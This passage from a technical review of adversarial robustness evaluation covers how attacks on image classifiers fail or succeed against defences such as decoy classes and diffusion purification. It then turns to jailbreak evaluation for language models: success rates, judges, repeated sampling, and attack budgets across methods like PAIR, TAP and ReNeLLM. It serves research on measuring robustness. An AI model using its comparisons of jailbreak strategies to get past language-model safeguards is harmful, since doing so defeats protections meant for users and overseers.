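| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

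The evaluator runs the first two tests on about ten images before the attack and the next three after it. If the tests find no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries the unlimited attack on a small sample.

To test for unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

V = min( average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀, 1 )

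On a CIFAR-10 image, such a move changes a typical value by less than a hundredth of one colour step, so a smooth network's loss barely changes. Pintor and colleagues flag the image if V is 10% or more.

The check for incomplete optimisation divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten iterations by the range of the best loss during the run, and flags results of 1% or more. If the best loss rose from 0.2 to 4.2, including 0.1 in the last ten iterations, the result is 0.1/4.0, or 2.5%, so the attack should run for longer.

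Silent success is a simple and common programming mistake. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tried the indicators on seven defences, with 100 images each. The APGD column gives the lower result from one run with cross-entropy and one with DLR:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
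| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Every original attack triggered at least one indicator, while an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. APGD with two losses worked about as well as the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. The other three needed more than a standard loss. The k-winners model and the random transformations required averaging over many noisy copies of the image, and JPEG compression required a substitute for its missing gradient.

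Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because others had already broken them, so the results show that the indicators detect known failures. It is unclear how often they miss unfamiliar ones, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator triggers.

### RobustBench's rules, flag and extra column

Croce and colleagues exclude models from the RobustBench leaderboards if a fixed set of attacks can't be used to evaluate them fairly. An eligible model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Zero gradients disable three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Randomness makes both the gradient and the final score noisy, and with an optimisation loop, the gradient takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that defences with these features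 usually make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

The leaderboard flags AutoAttack's result for an accepted model as potentially unreliable when Square Attack, a black-box attack, finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because black-box search is difficult and needs a lot of computation.

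A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation on record. This is the figure to use when judging a model. If it is well below AutoAttack's figure, someone has found a weakness that AutoAttack missed. Equal figures may only mean that nobody has tried a tailored attack.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six published defences, most of them from RobustBench, and concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable because unlimited APGD attacks failed on some images. For five of the models, the attacks failed on two to five images out of ten. Calling these evaluations unreliable seems too strong for conventional adversarially trained models. An unlimited attack moves far from the original image, into regions that an attack at 8/255 never reaches, and later attacks have typically lowered such models' robust accuracy by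 only a few tenths of a percentage point. The sixth model's result is more doubtful, because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images and the model kept 90% accuracy at 8/255 with both losses.

### Decoy classes

A defence can meet all three of RobustBench's entry rules and still cause AutoAttack to overestimate its robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that pair each real class with a decoy, so a ten-class model has 20 logits. In training, the network learns to assign ordinary cat photographs to "cat" and attacked ones to "cat decoy". When the model is in use, a final step maps "cat decoy" back to "cat".

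An attack that only tries to lower the "cat" logit below some other logit will usually end up at the decoy, where the final answer is still right. The following made-up logits are for a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Cat decoy | Dog | Dog decoy | Ordinary margin | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| After the attack | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | +3 | −3.5 |

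The ordinary margin loss has risen from −1 to +3, which would normally mean success. But the attack succeeds only if some logit outside the cat pair exceeds both logits in the pair:

Correct margin = max(zᵢ for i outside the pair) − max(z_y, z_decoy)

By this measure, the image is further from misclassification than when the attack began.

DAWA is an adaptive attack, which means that its designers tailored it to this defence. It maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its decoy, after dividing the logits by the gap between the top two to reduce rounding errors. The weight on the true class is

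α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_decoy) ) )

and the decoy gets 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the best setting on one of the defences, α is 0.88 before the attack in the example and 0.002 after it. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever of the two is currently protecting the right answer, but it switches smoothly. A nearly abrupt switch worked less well.

Yu and colleagues tested DAWA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, on decoy networks built with three kinds of adversarial training:

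| Training method | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 iterations | DAWA, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

A figure in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% instead of 58.61% and 29.52%, but the drop is about 30 points either way. AutoAttack was not short of computation, because DAWA beat its result on the first network within three iterations. On that network, 100 iterations with the ordinary margin loss left 73.03% accuracy, ten points more than cross-entropy did. This fits the explanation, because the margin loss always targets the strongest rival, which is usually the decoy.

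The four basic checks could easily miss this failure. The gradients aren't zero, extra iterations lead to the same decoy, and a black-box attack with the ordinary margin loss optimizes the same wrong objective. A better test is to compare the attack's record of successes with the model's final predictions. If an image counts as broken under the loss but the finished system still classifies it correctly, the attack is optimizing the wrong objective.

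Replacing each pair of logits with the larger of the two would give any standard attack the correct goal. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output isn't enough, but their results don't isolate that comparison.

### Purification and its gradients

Purification defences try to remove the attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier. A diffusion-based purifier adds random noise to the image, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in many small steps. An energy-based purifier moves the image in many small random steps towards images that are likely according to a network.

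To attack such a system properly, the evaluator has to compute the gradient back through every step, which can require more memory than a graphics processor has. Many evaluators have therefore used a shortcut called BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation). The attack runs the purifier normally in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the purifier with a simple substitute, often one that returns the image unchanged.

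The shortcut works when the purifier changes the image very little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that blurring and JPEG compression come close to meeting this condition, while diffusion makes large structured changes even to clean images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on 60 web-shop pages shown to AI agents. Accuracy with a JPEG defence was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attack used BPDA.

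For diffusion, the shortcut fails badly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the full gradient by saving only the image after each purification step and recalculating the rest when needed. This keeps graphics memory constant however many steps there are, but roughly doubles the running time. They ran PGD on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 100 iterations and 20 random draws per gradient:

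| Purifier | Accuracy with BPDA | Accuracy with full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (diffusion in continuous time) | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion in discrete steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based | 49.80% | 6.08% |

DiffPure's developers had reported 70.64% using a different approximation. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% with APGD in place of PGD. *ADBM* (2024) had already reported 45.83% under full gradients, so two separate evaluations produced figures in the low to middle forties.

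The compute budget is much larger than for ordinary classifiers. The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 steps per image, so 100 iterations with 20 draws each require three million purification steps, before counting the backward passes. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that a model isn't robust just because its gradients are hard to compute, since an attacker with enough resources can still compute them. A defender could reply that real attackers have limited resources, but that would be a claim about how much compute an attack needs, and the defender would have to state the amount.

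A second problem is that the measured accuracy depends on the random draws. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Scoring each image on a single draw gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 draws per image, the accuracies ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%, a difference of two images.

Careless scoring can also make a defence look too weak. The earlier DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy for the continuous diffusion purifier. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's code and scored the results with 50 draws, they got 61.57%. They warn that stopping an evaluation at the first unlucky draw overstates the attack's success.

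The right way to score an attack depends on how the system will run. If an attacked image fools the purifier on 30% of draws, a system that combines 50 draws will usually classify it correctly. But if the system uses one draw per request and the attacker can send the image ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The threat model therefore has to specify how many draws the system combines and how many attempts the attacker gets.

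Using AutoAttack's version for randomised models doesn't rule out a failed attack, since *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases in which it was weaker on purifiers than the standard version. Attacks that aren't limited by the usual norms can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks, reduced the robust accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. That result isn't comparable with the 42.75% because DiffBreak's limit isn't an ℓ∞ distance. Talluri's literature review in *AUTO-ART* (2026) says the DiffBreak study also defeated purifiers that take a majority vote over several draws.

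### Masking in ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training can produce misleading gradients without any added component. At each step, the training program attacks the current network and then adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. The training loss falls whether the adjustment makes the network more robust or distorts the loss surface so that this particular attack stops finding adversarial examples.

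Talluri describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found the second outcome in TRADES, the method that balances accuracy against stable predictions. It occurred under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on stability. The widely tested TRADES network for CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to have the problem, since AutoAttack and the much longer MultiTargeted attack give results within 0.01 points of each other. A sound evaluation of one TRADES network therefore doesn't show that an evaluation of another with different settings is sound.

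Li and colleagues looked for masking with a quantity called the first-order stationarity condition, or FOSC. Let x₀ be the original image, x the point where the attack ended and g the gradient there. Under ℓ∞,

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − g · (x − x₀)

FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient predicts within the limit. Suppose an image has two values, the limit is 8 steps per value and the gradient is (3, −1). If the attack has moved the values by +8 and −8, FOSC is 32 − 32 = 0, so the gradient predicts no further rise. If it has moved both by +8, FOSC is 32 − 16 = 16. If FOSC stays high after a long attack, this suggests that following the gradient doesn't raise the loss as much as the gradient predicts. FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it can't replace the check for zero gradients.

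Talluri's testing software uses FOSC as a warning before the main attacks, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations FOSC flagged did have masking. This figure does not measure how many masked models FOSC failed to flag.

The review also describes a subtler problem called imbalanced gradients, where one of the two logits in the margin loss has a much larger gradient and the attack follows that logit almost exclusively. An attack that starts with one logit alone and then uses both was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. PMA's two stages work in much the same way.

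Combining adversarial training with another defence makes masking a greater concern. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the other defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have worked on all 13. For each defence, they read the paper and its code, guessed why the original evaluation might have failed, built a new loss and revised it after each attempt. Seven of the attacks relied partly on targeting the whole system, including any preprocessing. Five relied partly on replacing a loss that could reach its maximum without fooling the model, which is the same kind of fault that decoy classes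 exploit.

Some of the 13 defences took much less insight to break. The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence used only ten PGD steps, and Pintor and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with unmodified APGD. On the k-winners model, however, APGD only reduced accuracy to 28%, while their repaired attack reduced it to 9%.

The evidence shows that no fixed attack is enough, but it doesn't rule out a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do this. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published defences and added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that Carlini co-wrote, which presents defences in clear, simplified code. An agent receives the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy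 on them is less than half its ordinary accuracy.

In March 2025, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 18 of 24. The paper gives both six and nine as the number of defences this agent broke in the published code. The exercises use known defences, so the lower success rates on the published code suggest that messy code was a large part of the difficulty.

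The number of defences on which the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent completed each stage supports this:

| Stage | Defences completed (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model as a single function | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a useful result from one gradient step | 13 |
| Break it with a full iterative attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had to work on an attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The failures at the next two stages are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The agent couldn't replace some non-differentiable parts, and it never worked out how to repair gradients that pointed the wrong way. In one case, it wrote a substitute gradient that just added up the input pixels.

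These results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The tested models are several generations old, and the most common failure was in ordinary programming, where agents were improving quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Even in the 2025 results, agents broke some published defences without human help, so "cannot be automated" is not literally true. Some of those defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't improve its results much.

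The benchmark also sets a lower bar than a proper evaluation would. An agent that lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 44% passes, even if a better attack would reach 5%. An evaluator can still use whatever the agent finds, because the altered images are easy to verify. If the agent finds nothing, the evaluator has learned little about the defence and still needs to design an attack by hand. The agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in model fees in 2025, which is cheap enough to try it first.

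## Budgets and targets in tests of language models

Tests of language models usually start from a list of harmful requests that the model should refuse. A jailbreak is an input intended to make the model answer one of these requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

### What replaces ε

For images, a suitable ε keeps the right answer the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model should never produce certain content, whatever the input. Researchers therefore rarely limit how far an input may differ from the original request. They limit the attacker's resources instead:

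| Limit | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Target calls | How many answers the attacker may get from the tested model for each request |
| Added text | How many tokens (words or parts of words) the attacker may add |
| Turns | Whether the attack is a single message or a conversation, and how long |
| Computation | How much arithmetic all the models involved may perform |
| Other models | Which models may help to write inputs or score answers, and how often |

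Limits on calls to the target model, computation and added text can't replace one another. Two attacks that each call the target ten times may differ a hundredfold in computation, and an attack that adds little text may need thousands of calls.

### Judging success

An evaluator can check a classifier's prediction against the true label. For free text, evaluators have to judge whether an answer really gives harmful help, and they usually use software to do this. Some programs only look for refusal phrases. Others are trained classifiers, or language models that follow written criteria.

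In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared a phrase check, a classifier and a language model as judges of attack success in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using eight attacks, three small open models and 50 requests. Attacks that rely on translation succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. They ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase check and the classifier, but last under the language model. Nobody had validated the language-model judge on these answers, so 2.7% may be wrong too. But 31 of the 50 final answers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed from one model merely translated the request back into English, which the phrase check could count as success.

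A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = (true-positive rate) · a + (false-positive rate) · (1 − a)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. If the judge detects 76% of the successes on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If it detects 90% of the successes on the second model and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%.

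The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from a published test, and only one clearly violated the policy it was meant to break.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%.

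Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks that ignored how many answers each could choose from. The reported success rates were 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack could choose from 392 answers per request and the older one got a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 answers would succeed 98% of the time.

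The formula fails if the tries aren't independent. A model set to answer deterministically will normally repeat its answer, so asking again adds nothing. An attack that adapts to earlier answers may do better on later tries, and a provider may block the account after a few suspicious calls.

The formula also fails if an evaluator applies it to an average over requests of different difficulty. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% success rate across requests after 100 tries each, but the expected rate is 43%.

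Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied how to predict success after many tries from a smaller test. Applying the formula to each request's observed rate usually gives too low a figure, because a request with no success in 100 tries counts as impossible. They instead assume that the requests' true probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

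predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) · (n/N)ᵇ

Fitting the distribution to the first n tries gives the exponent b. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and b is 0.3, the predicted success rate within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·³, or 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request formula. A fitted exponent applies only to the same combination and the same kind of requests.

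More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if every answer was harmless.

### The matched baseline

An attack that gets several answers per request may succeed largely because of the extra tries. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers per request, the evaluator should submit the unchanged request five times as well as once, using the same model and settings.

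Suppose an attack gets five answers to each of 100 requests and succeeds on 40 of the requests. With the original wording, 8 requests succeed when each is asked once and 25 when each is asked five times. The altered wording then adds 15 percentage points, not the 32 obtained by comparing five attempts with one. Evaluators should also record the result for each request. If 20 of the baseline's 25 successes are among the attack's 40, the attack adds 20 new requests and misses five that succeeded when the original wording was repeated.

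Repetition alone can greatly raise the success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests once, none of the answers counted as successful under any of the three judges. They then collected 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. Attacks succeeded on 100% of the requests according to the phrase check, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%.

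Chouldechova and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 83% on a Llama 2 model by sending 160 unchanged requests 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. The requests came from the test with the doubtful political questions, so some of the 83% probably reflects harmless requests that the model was right to answer.

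In their own main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues gave the baseline of unchanged requests one answer each, but gave an attack called rewriting up to 25. They did show how much the number of answers matters. On the Vicuna model, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception, with one answer per request, scored 32%. When both could produce at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

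### Equal target calls in Fair ASR

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) gave different attacks the same number of calls to the target model. Its protocol stops an attack at the first success or when the calls run out. Every separately generated answer counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers and any answers an attack collects while warming up. The protocol counts calls to helper models separately.

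They tested 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls per request. The table shows average success rates for five of the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
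| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

TAP leads Best-of-N by 9.2 points at five calls but trails it by 7.0 at 100, so a paper that reported only one of these budgets could put either attack ahead. Among the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked at each budget, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

ReNeLLM comes first at every budget, but its lead depends on the models tested. With 20 calls on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 35.3% and TAP averaged 35.0%. That test also used a different judge, but ReNeLLM still reached 96% and 83% under the new judge on two open models from the main test, so the change of models probably explains most of the drop.

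Counting only calls to the target model can hide differences in how much attacks rely on helper models. To succeed on 60% of requests against one Llama model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call per request but made an average of 17.5 calls to its helper model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 helper calls. He and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol leaves out token use, prices, conversations of several turns and the human work of writing templates. Leaving out this human work favours attacks with ready-made inputs. A set of eight fixed templates had an average success rate of 90.7% on another test set, higher than every automated attack except ReNeLLM.

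### Three ways to account for cost

A success rate at a fixed number of calls treats a success on the first call and one on the last as equal. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a cost-aware success rate that gives late successes less credit, since every extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores

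1 − c · (K/N)²

where K is the number of target calls after the first, N is the most allowed and c is the penalty, which they set at 0.2. A success on the first call scores 1, one that uses half of the extra calls scores 0.95, and one that uses them all still scores 0.8.

A third method adds up the arithmetic performed by every model involved, much as evaluators count passes for image attacks. The three methods can disagree. Suppose two attacks get up to 20 target calls on each of 100 requests. Attack A succeeds on 50 requests, always on the last call. Attack B succeeds on 42, always on the first call, but makes 30 calls to an equally large helper model before each target call:

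| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 42% |
| Cost-aware success rate | 40% | 42% |
| Target calls in total | 2,000 | 1,202 |
| Calls to any model, per success | 40 | 887 |

B ranks first on the cost-aware rate only because of the chosen penalty. With c = 0.1, A would score 45%.

Another problem is that Menon and Cheng's cost-aware success rates do not compare attacks fairly. PAIR's success rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its cost-aware rates were exactly four-fifths of these, so every success received the full penalty. PAIR lost 20% of its score with a budget of 20, while GCG lost only about 15% with 250 steps, which is possible only if N was different for each attack. GCG's penalty also counted only the steps up to the one that produced its chosen input, although it ran all 250. A fair comparison needs the same N for every attack and a count of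 all the calls made.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the computation-based method. They estimate that one forward run takes about 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, and they include the target, any helper model and the judge. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of them. On one eight-billion-parameter model, the order of three attacks changed:

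| Attack | Success within ten steps | Computation to reach 50% (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 |
| JailBroken | 67% | 40.9 |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 |

The measure can also show differences that success rates hide. JailBroken's success rate fell only from 99% to 94% between the 0.5-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of another model, but the attack needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach 50%. GCG needed 20 times as much.

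The absolute figures are doubtful, though. A single call to the eight-billion-parameter judge, with an input of about 2,000 tokens, takes roughly 32 trillion operations by the stated formula, but the reported total for JailBroken on one model is 9.2 trillion. GCG's high compute use is still plausible because each step runs the target more than 100 times, but the twofold gap between the other two attacks is less certain.

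He and colleagues object that outsiders can't calculate how much computation an attack on a closed model uses, because the model's size is secret, and that the same amount of computation can involve very different numbers of target calls. Target calls are therefore the better main budget for attacks on a hosted service. Computation is more informative for open models, which an attacker can run privately without limits on calls. The cost-aware rate is at most a supplement to the ordinary success rate.

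Whichever unit evaluators choose, a low budget can make a defence look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences with stronger adaptive attackers. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

### Inputs for one request or for many

In a single-target design for language models, the attacker fits an input to one request on one model, while in a multi-target design the same input has to work for many requests, many models or both. These terms have a different meaning for image attacks, where a multi-target search aims at several wrong classes in turn.

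Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the model, requests and judge used to prepare an attack from those used to test it. An attack is direct if the attacker prepares the input on the tested model, and a transfer attack if the attacker prepares it on another model. Evaluators who claim that an input works for many requests need to test it on requests that were not used to prepare it.

Success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues fitted inputs to a small open model, and within ten steps the inputs succeeded on 99% of requests. The same inputs succeeded on 15% of requests on a larger model, and further preparation brought little improvement. When an input is meant to work on several models, evaluators should report the share of requests for which it works on every model. If it works for 60% of requests on each of two models, that share could be anywhere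 from 20% to 60%.

Shared preparation has to appear in the budget too. If preparation takes F calls, the attacker uses the input on m requests and each use takes u calls, the cost per request is

F/m + u

An attack that takes 10,000 calls to prepare (F) and one call per use (m) averages 101 calls per request over 100 requests and two over 10,000. If success rates are equal, an attack that needs 20 calls to fit an input to each request would use fewer calls in total for up to 526 requests. Evaluators should therefore report F and m separately, so that readers can calculate the total for other numbers of requests.

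F should include failed preparation runs, just as an image attack's budget should include the passes spent on tuning it. Preparation on the target should count toward target calls, as warm-up answers do in Fair ASR. Preparation on a private copy or another model should count toward computation, because the target's provider never sees it.

### Is progress measurable at all?

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older problems with image classifiers. They are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and the attacker's inputs have no natural limit. Some attackers can also retrain the model.

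The problems are harder to solve because automated search works less well on text. PGD finds better adversarial images than people do, but human experts still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss. A low success rate may therefore be due to a weak search, and developers can't simply generate the worst inputs and train against them.

Judges make evaluation harder. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, making the defence look nearly perfect. Providers also change closed models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

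One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and researchers have now moved on to the real one. They agree that showing a real weakness is valuable even when the harm is hard to quantify, but they doubt that researchers who still haven't solved the toy problem can measure progress on the full one. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. This is narrower than the claim in their full title, that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

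A better reply draws on what Ehghaghi and colleagues call the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. Security engineers can ask whether an attack takes more effort than it is worth without setting a formal limit on every possible input. A defence that raises the number of calls needed for an attack from ten to 10,000 is measurable progress, even if an attacker with enough calls still succeeds.

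The weakness of this reply is that an evaluation measures only the effort required by the attacks it includes. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures, an evaluator who had run only GCG on the eight-billion-parameter model would have estimated the effort needed to reach 50% at nearly 13 times what JailBroken required. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense. The work factor also depends on the judge, because the effort per success is unreliable if the judge counts failed attacks as successes.

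Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding study narrower, well-defined problems. A test would come close to such a problem if it used a fixed set of clearly harmful requests, an unchanging open model, a cap on calls to the target and a judge checked against human labels. Its results would be comparable from year to year, though they would cover only the requests and attacks included in the test.

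## What a robust-accuracy number says about security

Suppose a developer measures a robust accuracy of 71.0% on 1,000 images and tells customers that the model is secure, or "71% secure". That claim depends on assumptions about the test images, the attacks, the attacker and the system around the model, and any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

### Sampling error

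A different set of 1,000 images would have given a slightly different figure. If the images are a random sample of those the model will meet, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

where p is the measured robust accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of images. For 71.0% on 1,000 images the margin is 2.8 points, which gives a range from 68.2% to 73.8%. On the 10,000 images of the full CIFAR-10 test set it would be 0.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and so about four times as much computation.

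The margin of error covers only the random choice of test images. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the images tested, so if the attack missed adversarial examples for any of the images counted as robust, the true figure is lower, possibly far below 68.2%.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely if they attack both on the same images. In this made-up example, model A has a robust accuracy of 71.0% and model B has 69.0%:

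| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 675 | 35 |
| A fails | 15 | 275 |

If each model had been tested on its own random 1,000 images, the margin on the two-point difference would be 4.0 points, and the evaluator could not tell which model was better. When both models are tested on the same images, the 950 on which both survive or both fail don't affect the difference. Only the other 50 do, so the margin shrinks to about 1.96 · √50/1,000, or 1.4 points. If the models were equally robust, those 50 would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15 less than 1% of the time.

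Pairing helps because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. An unlucky draw of hard images lowers both models' accuracy and leaves the gap much the same. To pair the results, evaluators have to save the result for every image as well as the total.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs three attacks on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and its robust-accuracy figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's. A random quarter of the test set would often differ from the whole by that much, and using fewer attacks than the leaderboard may have added to the gap. Readers can still compare the paper's models with one another because they were all tested on the same images, but they can't compare them with leaderboard entries.

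### The top of the leaderboard

In April 2026, these models led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255:

| Rank | Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Images behind the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 73.71% | 73.71% | – |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 61 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson) | 71.59% | 71.59% | 151 |
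| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% | 52 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 70.69% | 70.69% | 38 |

The top two models differ by 61 images out of 10,000. If their accuracies came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.2 percentage points, twice the gap. If the models were compared image by image on the same sample, the gap would exceed the margin of error as long as their results differed on fewer than about 970 images. The number may well be that low, because the second-place model is the first-place model with one operation added after training.

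The choice of attack matters more here than the choice of images. AutoAttack alone would put the MeanSparse model first, but APGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation then broke another 218 images, more than three times the gap between the top two. Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack column in *VanillaBench*, a comparison published in July, and calls this model the most robust, at 75.28%. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 has the same pattern, with the leader at 42.66% and another MeanSparse model 41 images behind at 42.25%, though AutoAttack alone had given it 44.78%.

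A buyer should therefore treat the top two as roughly equal at 8/255, though their order may differ at another ε. The list is also ageing, since none of the 98 defended models Bunzel counted on it was published after 2024.

### A million images from the web

A margin of error applies only to images from the same source as the sample. To try a very different source, Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a dataset drawn from a public collection of captioned web pictures. They discarded placeholders, icons and pictures with unusual features until a million were left.

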